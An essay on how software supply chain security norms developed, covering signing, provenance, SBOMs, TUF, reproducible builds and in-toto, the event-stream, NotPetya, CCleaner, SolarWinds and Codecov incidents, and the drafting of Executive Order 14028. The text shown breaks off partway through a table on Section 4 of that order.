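# How software supply chain security norms spread after major incidents, and what that suggests for AI agent safety

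## What is a software supply chain, and how was it defended before 2020?

A software supply chain is everything that goes into a finished program: the components outsiders wrote, the people who maintain them, and the tools that build and deliver the program. Few developers now write a program from scratch. Someone who needs to read a date or compress a file downloads a component that already does the job, and that component usually relies on others. An attacker who slips malicious code in at any point can reach everyone who installs the program. In *Open-Source Supply Chain Security*, the software engineer Russ Cox (2026) calls a supply chain attack "the nefarious alteration of trusted software before delivery", adapting a definition by Kim Zetter.

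Between 2018 and 2026, a series of these attacks led to new frameworks, rules for the public stores of components, purchasing conditions and a US executive order. Some of these measures are still in force; others lapsed or changed little in practice. In July 2026, the developers of AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps, had a serious incident. The history of software offers some evidence on whether safety practices for AI agents will also be adopted only after accidents.

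The danger is much older than the rules. Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* recounts a review of Multics, an early operating system, that the US Air Force began in 1972. The 1974 report described how someone could hide a "trap door" in an otherwise harmless part of the system, so that one very unlikely input would expose the machine's memory. Widespread software reuse is newer, and Cox writes that for decades it was only a lofty goal.

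### One program, from source code to user

The author of a program that shrinks photographs might write a few hundred lines of source code, the human-readable form of a program, and store them in a version control system, which records every change and who made it. Code for reading image files is tedious to write, so the author might download someone else's component for that from a package registry, a public store of reusable components such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The component has a maintainer, a person with the right to publish new versions, whom the author has probably never met.

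A build system is the set of machines and scripts that turn source code into the program users install. For each release, it fetches the source and the image component, runs a compiler (the tool that translates source code into instructions for the processor), runs some tests and packs the output into one file. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) calls each of these operations a step. A step takes in materials and turns out products, which commonly serve as materials for the next step. The packed file then goes to a registry, an app store or a download page, and the user's computer fetches it from there, often automatically.

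An attacker can enter this route through the maintainer's account. Anyone who can publish the image component can alter the photo program and every other program that uses the component. The attacker may steal a password or key, or may persuade the maintainer to hand over the role, which requires no break-in. Torres-Arias and colleagues surveyed 30 supply chain compromises from January 2010 to January 2019. In one, the attacker used a developer's key to upload a malicious Python package to PyPI.

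Attackers can also compromise the build system, changing the program during the build while the source code stays clean. Attackers did this to CCleaner, a free tool for tidying up computers, by getting into its build environment and planting a backdoor in a version that users downloaded more than two million times. Reading the source code doesn't protect against this. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021) point out in *Reproducible Builds* that open-source software once promised safety through public review, but that almost everyone now installs pre-built files, which nobody can review in the same way.

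Finally, the attacker can target a tool that the build system uses, such as the compiler or a testing script, because these tools run inside the build and can alter its output. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, warned in a 1984 lecture that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects a user from untrusted code. The 2010–2019 survey includes a case involving Xcode, Apple's toolkit for building apps. Build tools attract attackers because one compromised tool can affect the software of many developers, even if they made no mistakes in their own code.

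### Signing, provenance, SBOMs and self-attestation

Four kinds of evidence could help a user of the photo program tell that something had gone wrong. They come up repeatedly in the rules of the 2020s, and each is used to check something different.

Software signing attaches a cryptographic signature to the finished file. The author keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The check fails if a hacker replaces the photo program on the download server, but if the hacker altered the program before the author signed it, the malicious file has a valid signature and passes.

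Two incidents show that secure software signing depends on more than protecting the key. In 2008 an attacker got into a system at Red Hat, a Linux company, and had it sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines. Red Hat believed that the key itself never left its special hardware. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) nevertheless treats the power to have any file signed as equivalent to owning the key. Torres-Arias and colleagues describe another case, in which attackers redirected downloads of Linux Mint, an operating system, to a modified copy. Every package in the copy was signed, but the attackers still hijacked a hundred machines and formed them into a network within a couple of hours, because nothing forced a check of the copy as a whole.

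Provenance is a verifiable record of where, how and from what source somebody built a piece of software. For the photo program, it might show that a certain machine built version 1.4 of the source with a certain compiler version and produced a file with a certain checksum. (A checksum is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character changes.) Debian, a large volunteer-run Linux distribution, has a file format for such records. Lamb and Zacchiroli explain its use with an example in which Alice signs a statement of what she built, from which source and in which environment, and Bob compares her checksum with that of the file he downloaded. A record is only as reliable as the machine that writes it, so it helps most when someone else can repeat the build.

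A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components inside a program. Allan Friedman (2019), in *Stakeholders Prepare for Further Work on Software Transparency in 2020*, compares it to a "list of ingredients". The photo program's SBOM would name the image component, its version and the other components it relies on. If a researcher later finds a flaw in the image component, a hospital or a bank can look up whether its software is affected instead of asking every supplier. An SBOM does not detect tampering, because it would list a tampered version of the image component the same way as the original.

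Self-attestation is a seller's signed statement that it follows a required set of practices. If a government office wanted to buy the photo program, it could ask the author to declare in writing that the build machines are secure and that someone checks outside components before use. Unlike a signature or an SBOM, the declaration describes the seller's practices rather than a particular file. It takes little effort to produce, and a buyer needs further evidence to know whether it is true.

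### The defences on paper by November 2020

In December 2020 the public learned that attackers had compromised the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network software. By November 2020, researchers, volunteers and officials had published at least five relevant defences.

The Update Framework, or TUF, is the oldest of these defenses. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2017), which hosts open-source projects for cloud services, dates the specification to 2009 and credits it to Justin Cappos, a computer scientist. Justin Samuel, Nick Mathewson, Cappos and Roger Dingledine published the research paper in October 2010. The paper grew out of an updater for the Tor anonymity network and is about what happens after someone steals a signing key. In the update systems of the time, one stolen key was enough to defeat the system's security. Fedora, another Linux distribution, lost control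 of its signing server in August 2008 and sent users a replacement key in a package signed with the old, possibly stolen one.

TUF divides the power to sign among several roles with separate keys. The most important actions require signatures from a minimum number of keys, so a thief must steal several, and the owners can revoke a lost key. Samuel and colleagues also noticed that an attacker can do harm without forging anything. In what they call a freeze attack, the attacker keeps replaying an old reply so that the user's computer never receives notice of a security fix. TUF puts expiry dates on its signed information to prevent this.

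Large companies adopted TUF, but slowly. Docker, whose software packages programs for use on servers, built it into its product in August 2015. By December 2019 its users included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare, according to NYU Tandon's *Open-source system to secure software updates “graduates” to protect leading cloud services* (2019). That source is a press release from Cappos's own university, and it does not show how much of each company's software TUF covered. PyPI is stronger evidence of slow adoption, because it was one of the registries that the paper was meant to help. The authors had already tried a TUF prototype with Python's component installer in 2010. Python's developers accepted a plan to use TUF on PyPI in February 2020, and the first practical step, according to the news page of The Update Framework, was a ceremony on 30 October 2020 at which staff generated the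 keys.

TUF's designers also assumed that a project's internal processes were secure, a limitation that mattered a great deal later. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes TUF as guaranteeing only that the registry serves what its operators intend to serve. If the build system has already poisoned the photo program, TUF delivers the poisoned file unchanged.

Reproducible builds address that gap. A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source, tools and components gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Several people can then build the photo program independently and compare checksums. If an intruder has altered the program in one build system, that copy's checksum won't match the others. Ordinary builds differ from one run to the next for trivial reasons. The most common is that many tools write the current date into the file. Others record the folder where the build took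 place, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Debian's developers look for such causes by building every package twice under conditions as different as they can make them, with the second machine's clock set 18 months ahead.

Bitcoin and Tor were early users of reproducible builds. Debian's effort began in 2014 according to Lamb and Zacchiroli, or in 2015 according to *Lila* (2026), a paper on monitoring such builds. By 2021, more than 95% of the roughly 30,000 packages in Debian's development branch were reproducible. This is impressive for volunteers, but the figure only measures whether builds can be compared. Lamb and Zacchiroli concede that users still had no practical way to tell which checksum was valid when builders disagreed. The method also needs public source code, which most commercial sellers do not provide.

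In-toto, published in August 2019, argued that each of these measures secures one step but leaves files unprotected between steps. In its system, the project's owner signs a layout, a file that lists the steps, who may perform each one and which files may pass between them. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out, with their checksums. The user's computer then checks that every step took place, that the right party signed its record, and that the files that left one step are the ones that entered the next. If a file in the photo program changed between compiling and packing, the check would fail. The owner can also require several parties to perform a step and report the same result.

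Torres-Arias and colleagues estimated how three real installations of in-toto would have fared against their 30 historical attacks. The weakest would have stopped 83% of them, and the strongest, at the monitoring company Datadog, would have stopped them all. These percentages deserve some caution because the designers were assessing their own system after the fact. In 23 of the 30 cases the attackers never obtained a signing key, and any of the installations would have caught them. In the harder cases, including CCleaner, the outcome depended on whether the installation required signatures from more than one party. Few organisations used in-toto. It protected more than 8,000 cloud deployments through Datadog and another company, Control Plane, and Debian used it in its reproducible builds work, but CNCF's *in-toto Joint Security Assessment* (2019) counted only one public company case study.

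The work on SBOMs came from government. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, invited software makers and their customers to a first meeting on 19 July 2018. NTIA's notice, *Multistakeholder Process on Promoting Software Component Transparency* (2018), traces the idea to academic work of 1995 and lists existing formats, one of which had been an international standard since 2009. Officials took care to keep the effort from looking like regulation, and the notice says that solutions "need not be prescriptive or regulatory" and that the meetings would not set standards. In *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Redl at the 07/19/2018 Meeting* (2018), David Redl, the head of NTIA, told participants that tracking outside code was a well-understood best practice, but acknowledged that it was "one that not every vendor follows".

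The participants published their first documents in November 2019. The healthcare sector tried out SBOMs in a proof of concept, which was one of the original work streams. Medical device makers had shown interest before the meetings began. In mid-2020, NTIA was still planning discussions of technical obstacles, tools and a possible playbook (NTIA, 2020).

The last of the five is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Dodson, Souppaya and Scarfone (2020) published the first version on 23 April 2020 in *Mitigating the Risk of Software Vulnerabilities*. They acknowledged that they had gathered all its practices from existing documents, including Microsoft's development rules. The framework groups these practices under four headings: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing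 well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. Code signing and SBOMs appear as examples of how to protect code. The framework also includes a forerunner of attestation, an example in which buyers require suppliers of commercial components to provide evidence that they meet the buyer's security requirements.

The first SSDF offered little guidance on build systems. Dodson and colleagues wrote that "securing the development infrastructure or pipeline itself is out of scope". The exclusion was not quite consistent, because they also suggested a policy for developers' workstations and checking that compilers are genuine. Still, a company could follow the document faithfully and leave its build servers poorly guarded.

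Industry did not object to NIST's framework. Steve Lipner, director of the trade association SAFECode, wrote a week after publication that SAFECode and another trade group, BSA, had worked with NIST since planning began more than two years earlier. He hoped the framework would be widely adopted. It is hard to say who had changed anything because of it by November 2020, seven months after its publication.

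Set against the three points of attack on the photo program, the five defences cover the following ground.

| Defence | Maintainer's account | Build system | Build tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUF (2010) | Limits the damage from a stolen signing key | No protection | No protection |
| Reproducible builds (from 2014) | No protection if the source itself is malicious | Exposes tampering if others rebuild | Works only if the others have a clean copy of the tool |
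| in-toto (2019) | Helps if several people must sign | Helps if several builders must agree | Helps if the builders use different copies of the tool |
| SBOM documents (2019) | Help to find affected users afterwards | No protection | No protection |
| First SSDF (2020) | Restrict access to code and review changes | Out of scope | Check that tools are genuine |

Only reproducible builds and in-toto did much for the build system, and they had the fewest users among companies that sell software.

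### Written, required and followed

A norm is a practice that people in a field expect of one another. It is written when someone has published it, as NIST did with the SSDF. It is required when someone with power over developers, such as a government, a large customer or a registry, imposes consequences for ignoring it. It is followed when developers do it. Any of the three can be true without the others. Debian's volunteers made their packages reproducible although nobody required them to, while some vendors knew about Redl's best practice of tracking components but did not follow it.

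By November 2020 all five defences had been written down and a minority of organisations followed them, but none of the five documents was binding. NTIA had said it was not regulating, and NIST left each software producer to decide how far to go. TUF and in-toto were specifications that a project could adopt or ignore. Some older practices were mandatory in particular places. For example, Maven Central, the main registry for Java components, required components to be signed.

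Even organisations with good reason to defend their supply chains often did not. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 23 civilian agencies against seven basic practices for managing supply chain risks in information technology, including hardware. Few had implemented the practices, and none had fully implemented all of them, according to GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Take Urgent Action to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2020). The report appeared on 15 December 2020, days after the SolarWinds news, but the auditors had finished several months earlier, according to Nextgov's *GAO Issues ‘Wake-Up Call’ Report on Agencies’ Lax Supply Chain Security Management* (2020), so the findings describe what agencies were doing before the news broke. HSToday reported that the agencies most often cited a lack of federal guidance, and that several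 said they were waiting for a government council to issue some. This may have been an excuse, but it is also what one would expect if large organisations do little in response to written advice until someone makes it an instruction.

One way to compare incidents is to measure the lag, the time from an incident's public disclosure to a given response. After the Fedora break-in of August 2008, the TUF paper came 26 months later, Docker's adoption seven years later, and Python's decision to use TUF on PyPI eleven and a half years later. A norm can therefore be written soon after an incident but followed only much later. A lag does not establish a cause, however, and Tor's needs shaped TUF at least as much as the Fedora break-in did. The five defences already existed when the SolarWinds news broke, so the lag to a written norm hardly applies there. The lags worth measuring for SolarWinds run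 from disclosure to the first binding requirement and to a change in what developers did.

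## What changed after event-stream?

Event-stream is a small JavaScript component for handling data that arrives piece by piece. Dominic Tarr wrote it around 2011 and published it on npm. In 2018 he gave control of it to a stranger, who used it to try to steal bitcoin. The attack required no break-in or stolen key, so better protection of signing keys would not have helped.

### The attack

Tarr had lost interest in event-stream years before. In Changelog's *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise*, an interview recorded days after the news broke, he said he had twice replaced it with designs he liked better. Event-stream became popular only later, when a widely used build tool adopted it. Nobody paid him, and by then he was "basically ignoring it". At the start of September 2018, someone called right9ctrl emailed him and offered to spend a few hours a week on it. This was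 the first offer of help Tarr had received, and he accepted at once.

The new maintainer, right9ctrl, made some harmless improvements. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), right9ctrl released version 3.3.6, which relied on a new component called flatmap-stream, on 9 September. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* gives 4 September, but npm ran the registry and is more likely to be right. The malicious code may have come later. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event Stream*, an academic reconstruction, dates the poisoned version of flatmap-stream to 5 October.

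The target was Copay, a bitcoin wallet app from the company BitPay. *STAMPing on event-stream*, by the software consultant Hillel Wayne, explains that Copay's developers had never chosen event-stream, but used a component that used a second component that used it. The attacker also exploited npm's version numbers. By convention, a change in the last of the three numbers marks a bug fix, which other programs can accept without review, and the malicious version was numbered 3.3.6 to fit that pattern. Three days later right9ctrl published a clean version, 4.0.0. Developers who used event-stream directly would probably move to it, while those who received event-stream through other components got the malicious version.

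The malicious code was hard to find even for someone looking for it. It was encrypted and appeared only in the copy of flatmap-stream on npm, not in the copy on GitHub, where people read source code. The decryption key was the Copay project's description, so the code did nothing in any other program. When Copay's developers built a release, the code altered the app to find accounts with more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and send their private keys to the attacker's server.

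Nobody has published a figure for the losses. BitPay first said that no public release contained the code, then confirmed to npm that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did. Tarr told Changelog that the attack had failed completely, partly because he understood that the wallet was not fully released, but BitPay's confirmation makes his account doubtful.

Estimates of how far the code spread differ because people counted different things. The academic reconstruction puts event-stream's downloads at about 1.5 million a week, while *Event-stream* (Szulik, 2018) puts them at nearly 2 million. The Hacker News (2018) reported nearly 8 million downloads of the malicious version. CNCF's rough estimate is 12 million, which appears to be the weekly figure multiplied over two months and would assume that every download was of the malicious version. Download counts also don't show how many people were affected,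 because automated builds fetch the same component repeatedly.

### When npm found out

In late October, developers began to see a warning about an outdated encryption function the attacker had used. On 20 November Ayrton Sparling, known on GitHub as FallingSnow, worked out the cause and described it on event-stream's public issue page. (An Australian developer's account says 21 November, probably because of the time difference.) npm removed the malicious versions on 26 November and took over event-stream.

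npm wrote that its security team received word that same morning. Wayne concluded that people had told npm's support staff by 22 November at the latest, and probably on the 20th. Both accounts can be true, because the early messages went to a general support address and to Twitter. npm had announced a button for reporting vulnerabilities in August, in npm's *Three new features to help our users protect themselves*, but according to a correction that Wayne added later, a bug kept submissions from going through. One developer who tried the form and then tweeted at the company later learned from an npm executive that nobody had been watching its Twitter mentions over the Thanksgiving weekend. So 26 November is best read as the day the right team heard, six days after the public could have known.

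Tarr could not step in because, a few weeks after the handover, he had given up his rights to about 340 old modules and removed himself from event-stream as well. He told Changelog that if he had still had access, he would have withdrawn the bad version, and the story would probably never have made the news.

### What an unpaid maintainer owes

The discussion on the issue page soon turned from fixing the problem to blaming Tarr. *Popular NPM Package Compromised* (mjtsai, 2018) collects reactions from the first two days. Kenn White was appalled that the maintainer of such a popular package "hands over control to a rando stranger". The programmer Gary Bernhardt saw two camps, one blaming Tarr for giving the package to someone he didn't know and the other insisting that users must check all the code they run. Bernhardt thought neither offered a solution. A new project made with one popular template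 already had around a thousand dependencies, far too many to check, and the package authors in the thread plainly did not want to be responsible for vetting one another.

Dominic Tarr replied on 26 November with his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018), explaining that he had written the module for fun and got "literally nothing" from maintaining it. He also pointed out that npm developers had shared publishing rights freely since the early days. zerokspot's *On unmaintained dependencies* (2018) also describes handovers without thorough vetting as common, so Tarr had followed an existing norm.

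Below his statement, a critic replied that people sometimes have social and civic responsibilities they never asked for, whatever the licence says about legal ones. McQuaid, who maintains Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software, takes the opposite position in *Open Source Maintainers Owe You Nothing*, arguing that nearly every open-source licence disclaims all warranties, so maintainers have no obligations to users, and that forgetting this burns them out. In *Unless Explicitly Specified Otherwise, Open Source Software With Users Carries Moral Obligations*, matklad (2023) objects that a licence only settles whether users can sue, and argues that maintainers who publish installation instructions have invited people to use their software and owe them a little. In matklad's view, maintainers may always do nothing, but they should not be actively hostile to users.

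Tarr's case falls between those two rules. He meant no harm, but he did act, by giving a stranger the power to put code into thousands of other programs. Leaving event-stream alone would have been acceptable and safer. The critics seem right on this narrow point, and McQuaid's argument does little to rebut them because it is mainly about the duty to keep working.

It is much less clear that more care would have prevented the attack. The attacker's other contributions were good, so a cautious maintainer might have been fooled too. Tarr noted that if he had announced he was abandoning the package, the same person could have offered users a replacement. Copay also had about 2,700 dependencies, and Wayne estimated that about 1,700 people maintained them. A norm is a weak defence if it requires all of those people, many of them volunteers, never to misjudge a stranger.

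Proposals for sharing the burden fared no better. Szulik wanted companies to pay maintainers, a service that Szulik's employer, Tidelift, sells. Phil Haack, who had worked on a similar package manager for Microsoft, wrote on his blog, haacked, that he doubted money would fix the trust problem, because most maintainers have full-time jobs and lack time. Tarr preferred that people who depend on a module for their work take over maintaining it. The argument was still going on in June 2025, when Brockmeier (2025) reported that the maintainer of libxml2, a widely used component for reading structured data files, had stopped accepting security embargoes, under which maintainers keep a flaw secret until they have a fix.

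### What changed by the end of 2020

BitPay, the company under attack, changed fastest. Within weeks, it had locked Copay's dependencies so that they would change only with a major release, except for security patches, and had restricted the internet addresses the app could contact. The address restriction would have stopped this theft, but Wayne warns that it would not stop every such attack, since malicious code could instead make the wallet generate keys that are easy to guess.

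npm came close to a rule that fitted the attack. In npm's *The security risks of changing package owners*, published on 15 February 2019, the company discussed treating a change of maintainer as a breaking change, which would force the new owner to raise the first version number. Haack had made the same suggestion. Copay would then not have received right9ctrl's release automatically. But npm could not settle whether adding a second maintainer should count, and it worried that urgent security fixes would look like risky upgrades. It asked the public for ideas, and npm's list of security posts to the end of 2019 has no later post on the subject. A rule about handovers already existed, in fact: npm's terms of service forbade selling a package. When the maintainer of another component, koa-router, offered it for sale, npm told the maintainer so, and the package changed hands anyway.

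The measures npm did adopt mostly addressed other risks. In January 2019 it began revoking login tokens that developers had accidentally included in their packages (*Automated token revocation for when you accidentally publish a token*), and in June it extended this to tokens exposed on GitHub. Tarr had not leaked anything, so these steps fit event-stream less well than an incident in July 2018, in which an attacker took over an account behind ESLint, a popular code checker, and used it to collect other developers' tokens.

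npm's monitoring is a better candidate for real progress. In June 2019, according to npm (2019), its internal tools caught a similar attack on another wallet, Agama. The attacker had published a useful component, waited until the wallet's developers adopted it, and then added code to steal passphrases. npm said it had helped protect more than $13 million. CNCF's *Electron native notify* adds that some users did lose money. The malicious code had been on the registry for about 73 days by then. Sparling's warning about event-stream had come 72 days after version 3.3.6. So npm was now finding such code itself instead of relying on an observant stranger, but in this case at least it was no quicker.

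Most maintainers went on as before. Since October 2017, npm had offered two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. At the end of 2019, 9.27% of maintainers used it, and Baldwin wrote in *npm Security 2019 in Review* that the figure should be 100%. npm did not require it for maintainers of the top 100 packages until February 2022 (GitHub's *Top-100 npm package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022)), and it would not have stopped the event-stream handover, which Tarr made willingly. Users did not abandon event-stream either. Its code had not changed since November 2018, but in August 2026 ecosyste.ms still counted about 25 million downloads a month for the three packages linked to it.

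Governments did almost nothing about event-stream in particular, though the US vulnerability database run by NIST has an entry for the Copay compromise. The two voluntary American efforts of the period cannot have been responses to event-stream, because NTIA held its first meeting on SBOMs four months before Sparling's post, and NIST was already planning its development framework by the spring of 2018. In December 2018 Congress created the council whose guidance federal agencies were still awaiting two years later, but the main concern was suppliers with ties to Russia or China, such as Kaspersky and Huawei.

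### NotPetya and CCleaner

Two attacks in the previous year make it hard to attribute this to the small harm from the attack on Copay, which has no confirmed losses.

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence used the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to distribute destructive software now known as NotPetya. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. It spread by itself from the first infected machines through each company's network. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and put its losses at up to $300 million. The drug maker Merck and the delivery company FedEx also lost hundreds of millions. In 2018, Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, confirmed to *Wired* an estimate of $10 billion in total damage.

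The attack on CCleaner's build system came to light that September. The altered program carried its maker's valid signature and reached about 2.27 million people, but the attackers sent a second piece of malware to only about 40 computers, at large technology and telecommunications companies. Avast, which had just bought CCleaner's maker, worked with American law enforcement to shut down the attackers' server. Like BitPay, it also fixed its own product, in this case by moving the program's builds to its own systems.

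| | NotPetya | CCleaner | event-stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Update system of an accounting program | Build system | Voluntary handover by the maintainer |
| Victims | Companies in Ukraine and many other countries | 2.27 million users, about 40 computers singled out | Users of one bitcoin wallet |
| Damage | About $10 billion | No published total | No published total |
| US official response | Public blame, sanctions, criminal charges | Help in shutting down a server | A database entry |
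| New federal rules on how suppliers protect builds and updates, by November 2020 | None | None | None |

The aftermath of NotPetya suggests that large harm alone is not enough to produce rules for software makers. The White House called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" in February 2018, and it was sudden and visible, like what political scientists call a focusing event. Yet more than three years later, no federal rule required software companies to protect their update systems.

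NotPetya may still have had some influence on what people wrote. NTIA's meetings began almost 13 months after the attack, and in July 2018 American counterintelligence officials described 2017 as a turning point for attacks through software suppliers. This timing is consistent with NotPetya having had an influence, but it is weak evidence.

A likelier reason for the missing rules is that officials saw NotPetya chiefly as an act of Russian aggression. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the attackers in March 2018, the European Union did the same in July 2020, and the US Justice Department charged six Russian officers that October. Insurers took a similar view, and Merck and the food company Mondelez had to sue theirs after they cited war exclusions and refused to pay. Inside each network, NotPetya spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March 2017, so the obvious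 technical lesson was to install patches sooner, which was easier than securing suppliers.

The US government also had little leverage over M.E.Doc, a foreign product that American agencies did not buy. BitPay, Avast and npm could each change their own product or registry without outside approval, and they did so after incidents that cost far less than NotPetya. The scale of the damage seems to have mainly affected how hard governments pursued the attackers.

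## How did SolarWinds and Codecov lead to an executive order?

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold its software to the US government, unlike the maker of M.E.Doc. Its Orion programs help organisations manage their internal networks. In 2020 Russian intelligence used an Orion update to get into at least nine federal agencies. On 12 May 2021 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which used the government's position as a buyer to demand more secure software.

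### The altered Orion update

Nobody has established how the attackers first got into SolarWinds. In May 2021 the company said the most likely routes were an unknown flaw in an outside product, password guessing, or tricking an employee. In January 2021 it had dated the first intrusion to 4 September 2019, as Krebs on Security (2021) reported. But by May it had evidence that the attackers had been inside its email and development systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code into an Orion build.

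The attackers then used a tool that CrowdStrike, one of the security firms that worked on the investigation, analyzes in *SUNSPOT*. The tool started whenever the build server did and checked every second whether Microsoft's build program was running. If that program was building Orion, the tool swapped one source file for a malicious version, waited for the build to end and put the original back. To avoid errors that would have made SolarWinds' developers look more closely, the tool confirmed the original file's checksum before replacing it, and the malicious code switched off compiler warnings it might have caused. The source code in SolarWinds' version control system never changed, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

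SolarWinds signed the software containing the backdoor like any other release. *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) describes the backdoor as part of a digitally signed Orion plug-in, where it lay dormant for a while before contacting outside servers. Customers received it in releases from March to June 2020. The note that came with the update listed "bug fixes, increased stability and performance improvements" (WHYY, *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*).

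Most defences documented at the time would have missed this because they did not cover the build system. A second, independent build would have exposed the difference, unless the attackers had reached that build system too. SolarWinds later adopted a similar approach, and now builds its software in three separate environments with different login details and compares the results.

### Who received it and who was hacked

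FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the backdoor while investigating a breach of its own network. Its staff noticed a new phone registered to an employee's account and called the employee, who said it was not his. They searched their servers for weeks before they traced the intruder to the Orion update. FireEye announced the breach on 8 December 2020 and published *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) on 13 December. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told users to disconnect the software the same day, according to Stubbs and Satter.

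SolarWinds notified about 33,000 Orion customers and estimated that fewer than 18,000 might have installed an affected version, according to Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. The company later complained that the press had used the 18,000 figure as a count of victims. Some of those customers had downloaded the update but not installed it, and others had installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the attackers. SolarWinds concluded from a sample of internet address lookups that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the update.

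Official figures are similar to SolarWinds' own, which the company had an interest in keeping low. CISA (2021), the federal cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement on 5 January that the attackers had gone further with "a much smaller number" than 18,000, including fewer than ten US government agencies. In February Anne Neuberger, the White House official leading the response, counted nine agencies and about 100 companies. That is slightly more than SolarWinds' figure, possibly because the campaign also exploited other companies' products. The Aspen Institute put the number at a few hundred. The attackers therefore followed up on less than 1% of the organisations that downloaded the update by SolarWinds' and Neuberger's counts, and a few percent by the Aspen Institute's.

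### Codecov's script

While officials were still studying SolarWinds, an attacker was stealing passwords through a tool made by Codecov, whose service measures how much of a program its tests cover. Customers' build systems download and run a short script, called the Bash Uploader, to send their results to Codecov. Codecov (2021) traced the attack to a storage key that the attacker had extracted from a publicly available packaged copy of its software. With that key, the attacker could change the script that customers downloaded.

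The one-line change sent the attacker the address of the customer's code and the build system's environment variables, settings where developers often keep passwords and access keys. According to Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021), the altered script was online during 108 separate periods between 31 January and 1 April 2021. Codecov corrected it on 1 April and told customers on 15 April. The companies known to be affected include the security firm Rapid7, the communications company Twilio, Monday.com and the Japanese marketplace Mercari, and there may be hundreds in total.

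A customer discovered the alteration by noticing that the downloaded script did not match the checksum Codecov published on GitHub. Anyone who ran the script could have made the same comparison, yet 60 days passed before someone reported a mismatch. Verifying checksums was a very old, written norm that would have been sufficient for Codecov's users, but hardly any of them seem to have followed it. SolarWinds customers could not have detected the tampering this way, because a checksum from SolarWinds would have matched the malicious file.

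### Drafting the order

| Date | Days after the SolarWinds disclosure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2020 | 0 | FireEye discloses the Orion backdoor |
| 17 February 2021 | 66 | Neuberger announces planned executive action |
| 26 March 2021 | 103 | Reuters describes a draft order |
| 15 April 2021 | 123 | Codecov discloses the altered script |
| 28 April 2021 | 136 | Neuberger describes a nearly finished order |
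| 7 May 2021 | 145 | Colonial Pipeline shuts down |
| 12 May 2021 | 150 | Biden signs the order |

The evidence that SolarWinds led to the order is very direct. In February, Neuberger told reporters that the White House was working on nearly a dozen measures. About eight of them would probably become part of an executive action and were aimed at weaknesses found in the government's review of the attack, according to FCW's *Changes coming to federal cyber in wake of massive breach* (2021). Congress was also alarmed. At a House hearing on the attack, the opening statement released by the House Oversight Democrats focused on the victims, which included law enforcement, foreign affairs and national security agencies. Around the same time, FireEye argued that companies should have to report intrusions to a central government agency, and the order later called for something similar from federal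 contractors.

The draft that Reuters saw in March already had much of the final order's content. Edwards (2021) lists multi-factor login and encryption within agencies, an SBOM for critical programs, notice to federal customers after a breach, and an incident board, to be enforced through changes to purchasing rules. In KPBS's *Biden Order Will Require New Cybersecurity Standards In Response To SolarWinds Attack* (2021), an NPR interview from late April, Neuberger said a detailed study of SolarWinds had shown "major work to do" and that the order was a big part of it. She said buyers had no way to tell which network software was the most secure. Federal contractors would therefore have to prove that they followed practices such as keeping their development systems separate from the internet.

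Codecov probably had little or no influence on the order. Its disclosure came 20 days after the report of the draft and 27 days before the signing. Neuberger's interview took place 13 days after the disclosure, but the NPR article does not mention Codecov. The order's demand for controls on outside "tools, and services present in software development processes" fits the case well. But Reuters did not publish the draft's wording, so outsiders cannot date that phrase, and the findings about SolarWinds' build server were reason enough to include it. The one visible change from the reported draft is that the order calls for an SBOM for each product instead of only for critical programs. Codecov is an unlikely cause of that change, because no list of components would have exposed the altered script.

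Colonial Pipeline, which carries a large share of the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut down its pipeline on 7 May because of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. Drivers in several states queued for petrol. The White House mentioned Colonial alongside SolarWinds when it announced the order five days later, but a draft of the order already existed at least 42 days before the shutdown. The order's sections on software and on the review board mention neither ransomware nor pipelines, and its software rules are for companies that sell to the government. Colonial may have affected when the order was signed, though this is a guess from timing alone. In late March the order was reportedly as little as a week away (Arghire, in *US Gov Executive Order to Mandate Data Breach Disclosure*), and six weeks later it was still unsigned.

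### Section 4, clause by clause

The order has sections on sharing threat information, modernising the agencies' own systems and responding to incidents. Section 4 covers the software supply chain. The table matches its clauses, as printed in the Federal Register's *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), with the closest earlier text.

| Clause | Demand | Nearest earlier text |
|---|---|---|
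| (b)–(d) | NIST consults others and publishes guidelines | SSDF (2020) |
| (e)(i) | Separate build environments, audits of trust between systems, multi-factor login, few dependencies on company-wide products, encryption, monitoring | NIST's general catalogue of security controls (2020) for login, encryption and monitoring; the SSDF excluded build infrastructure |
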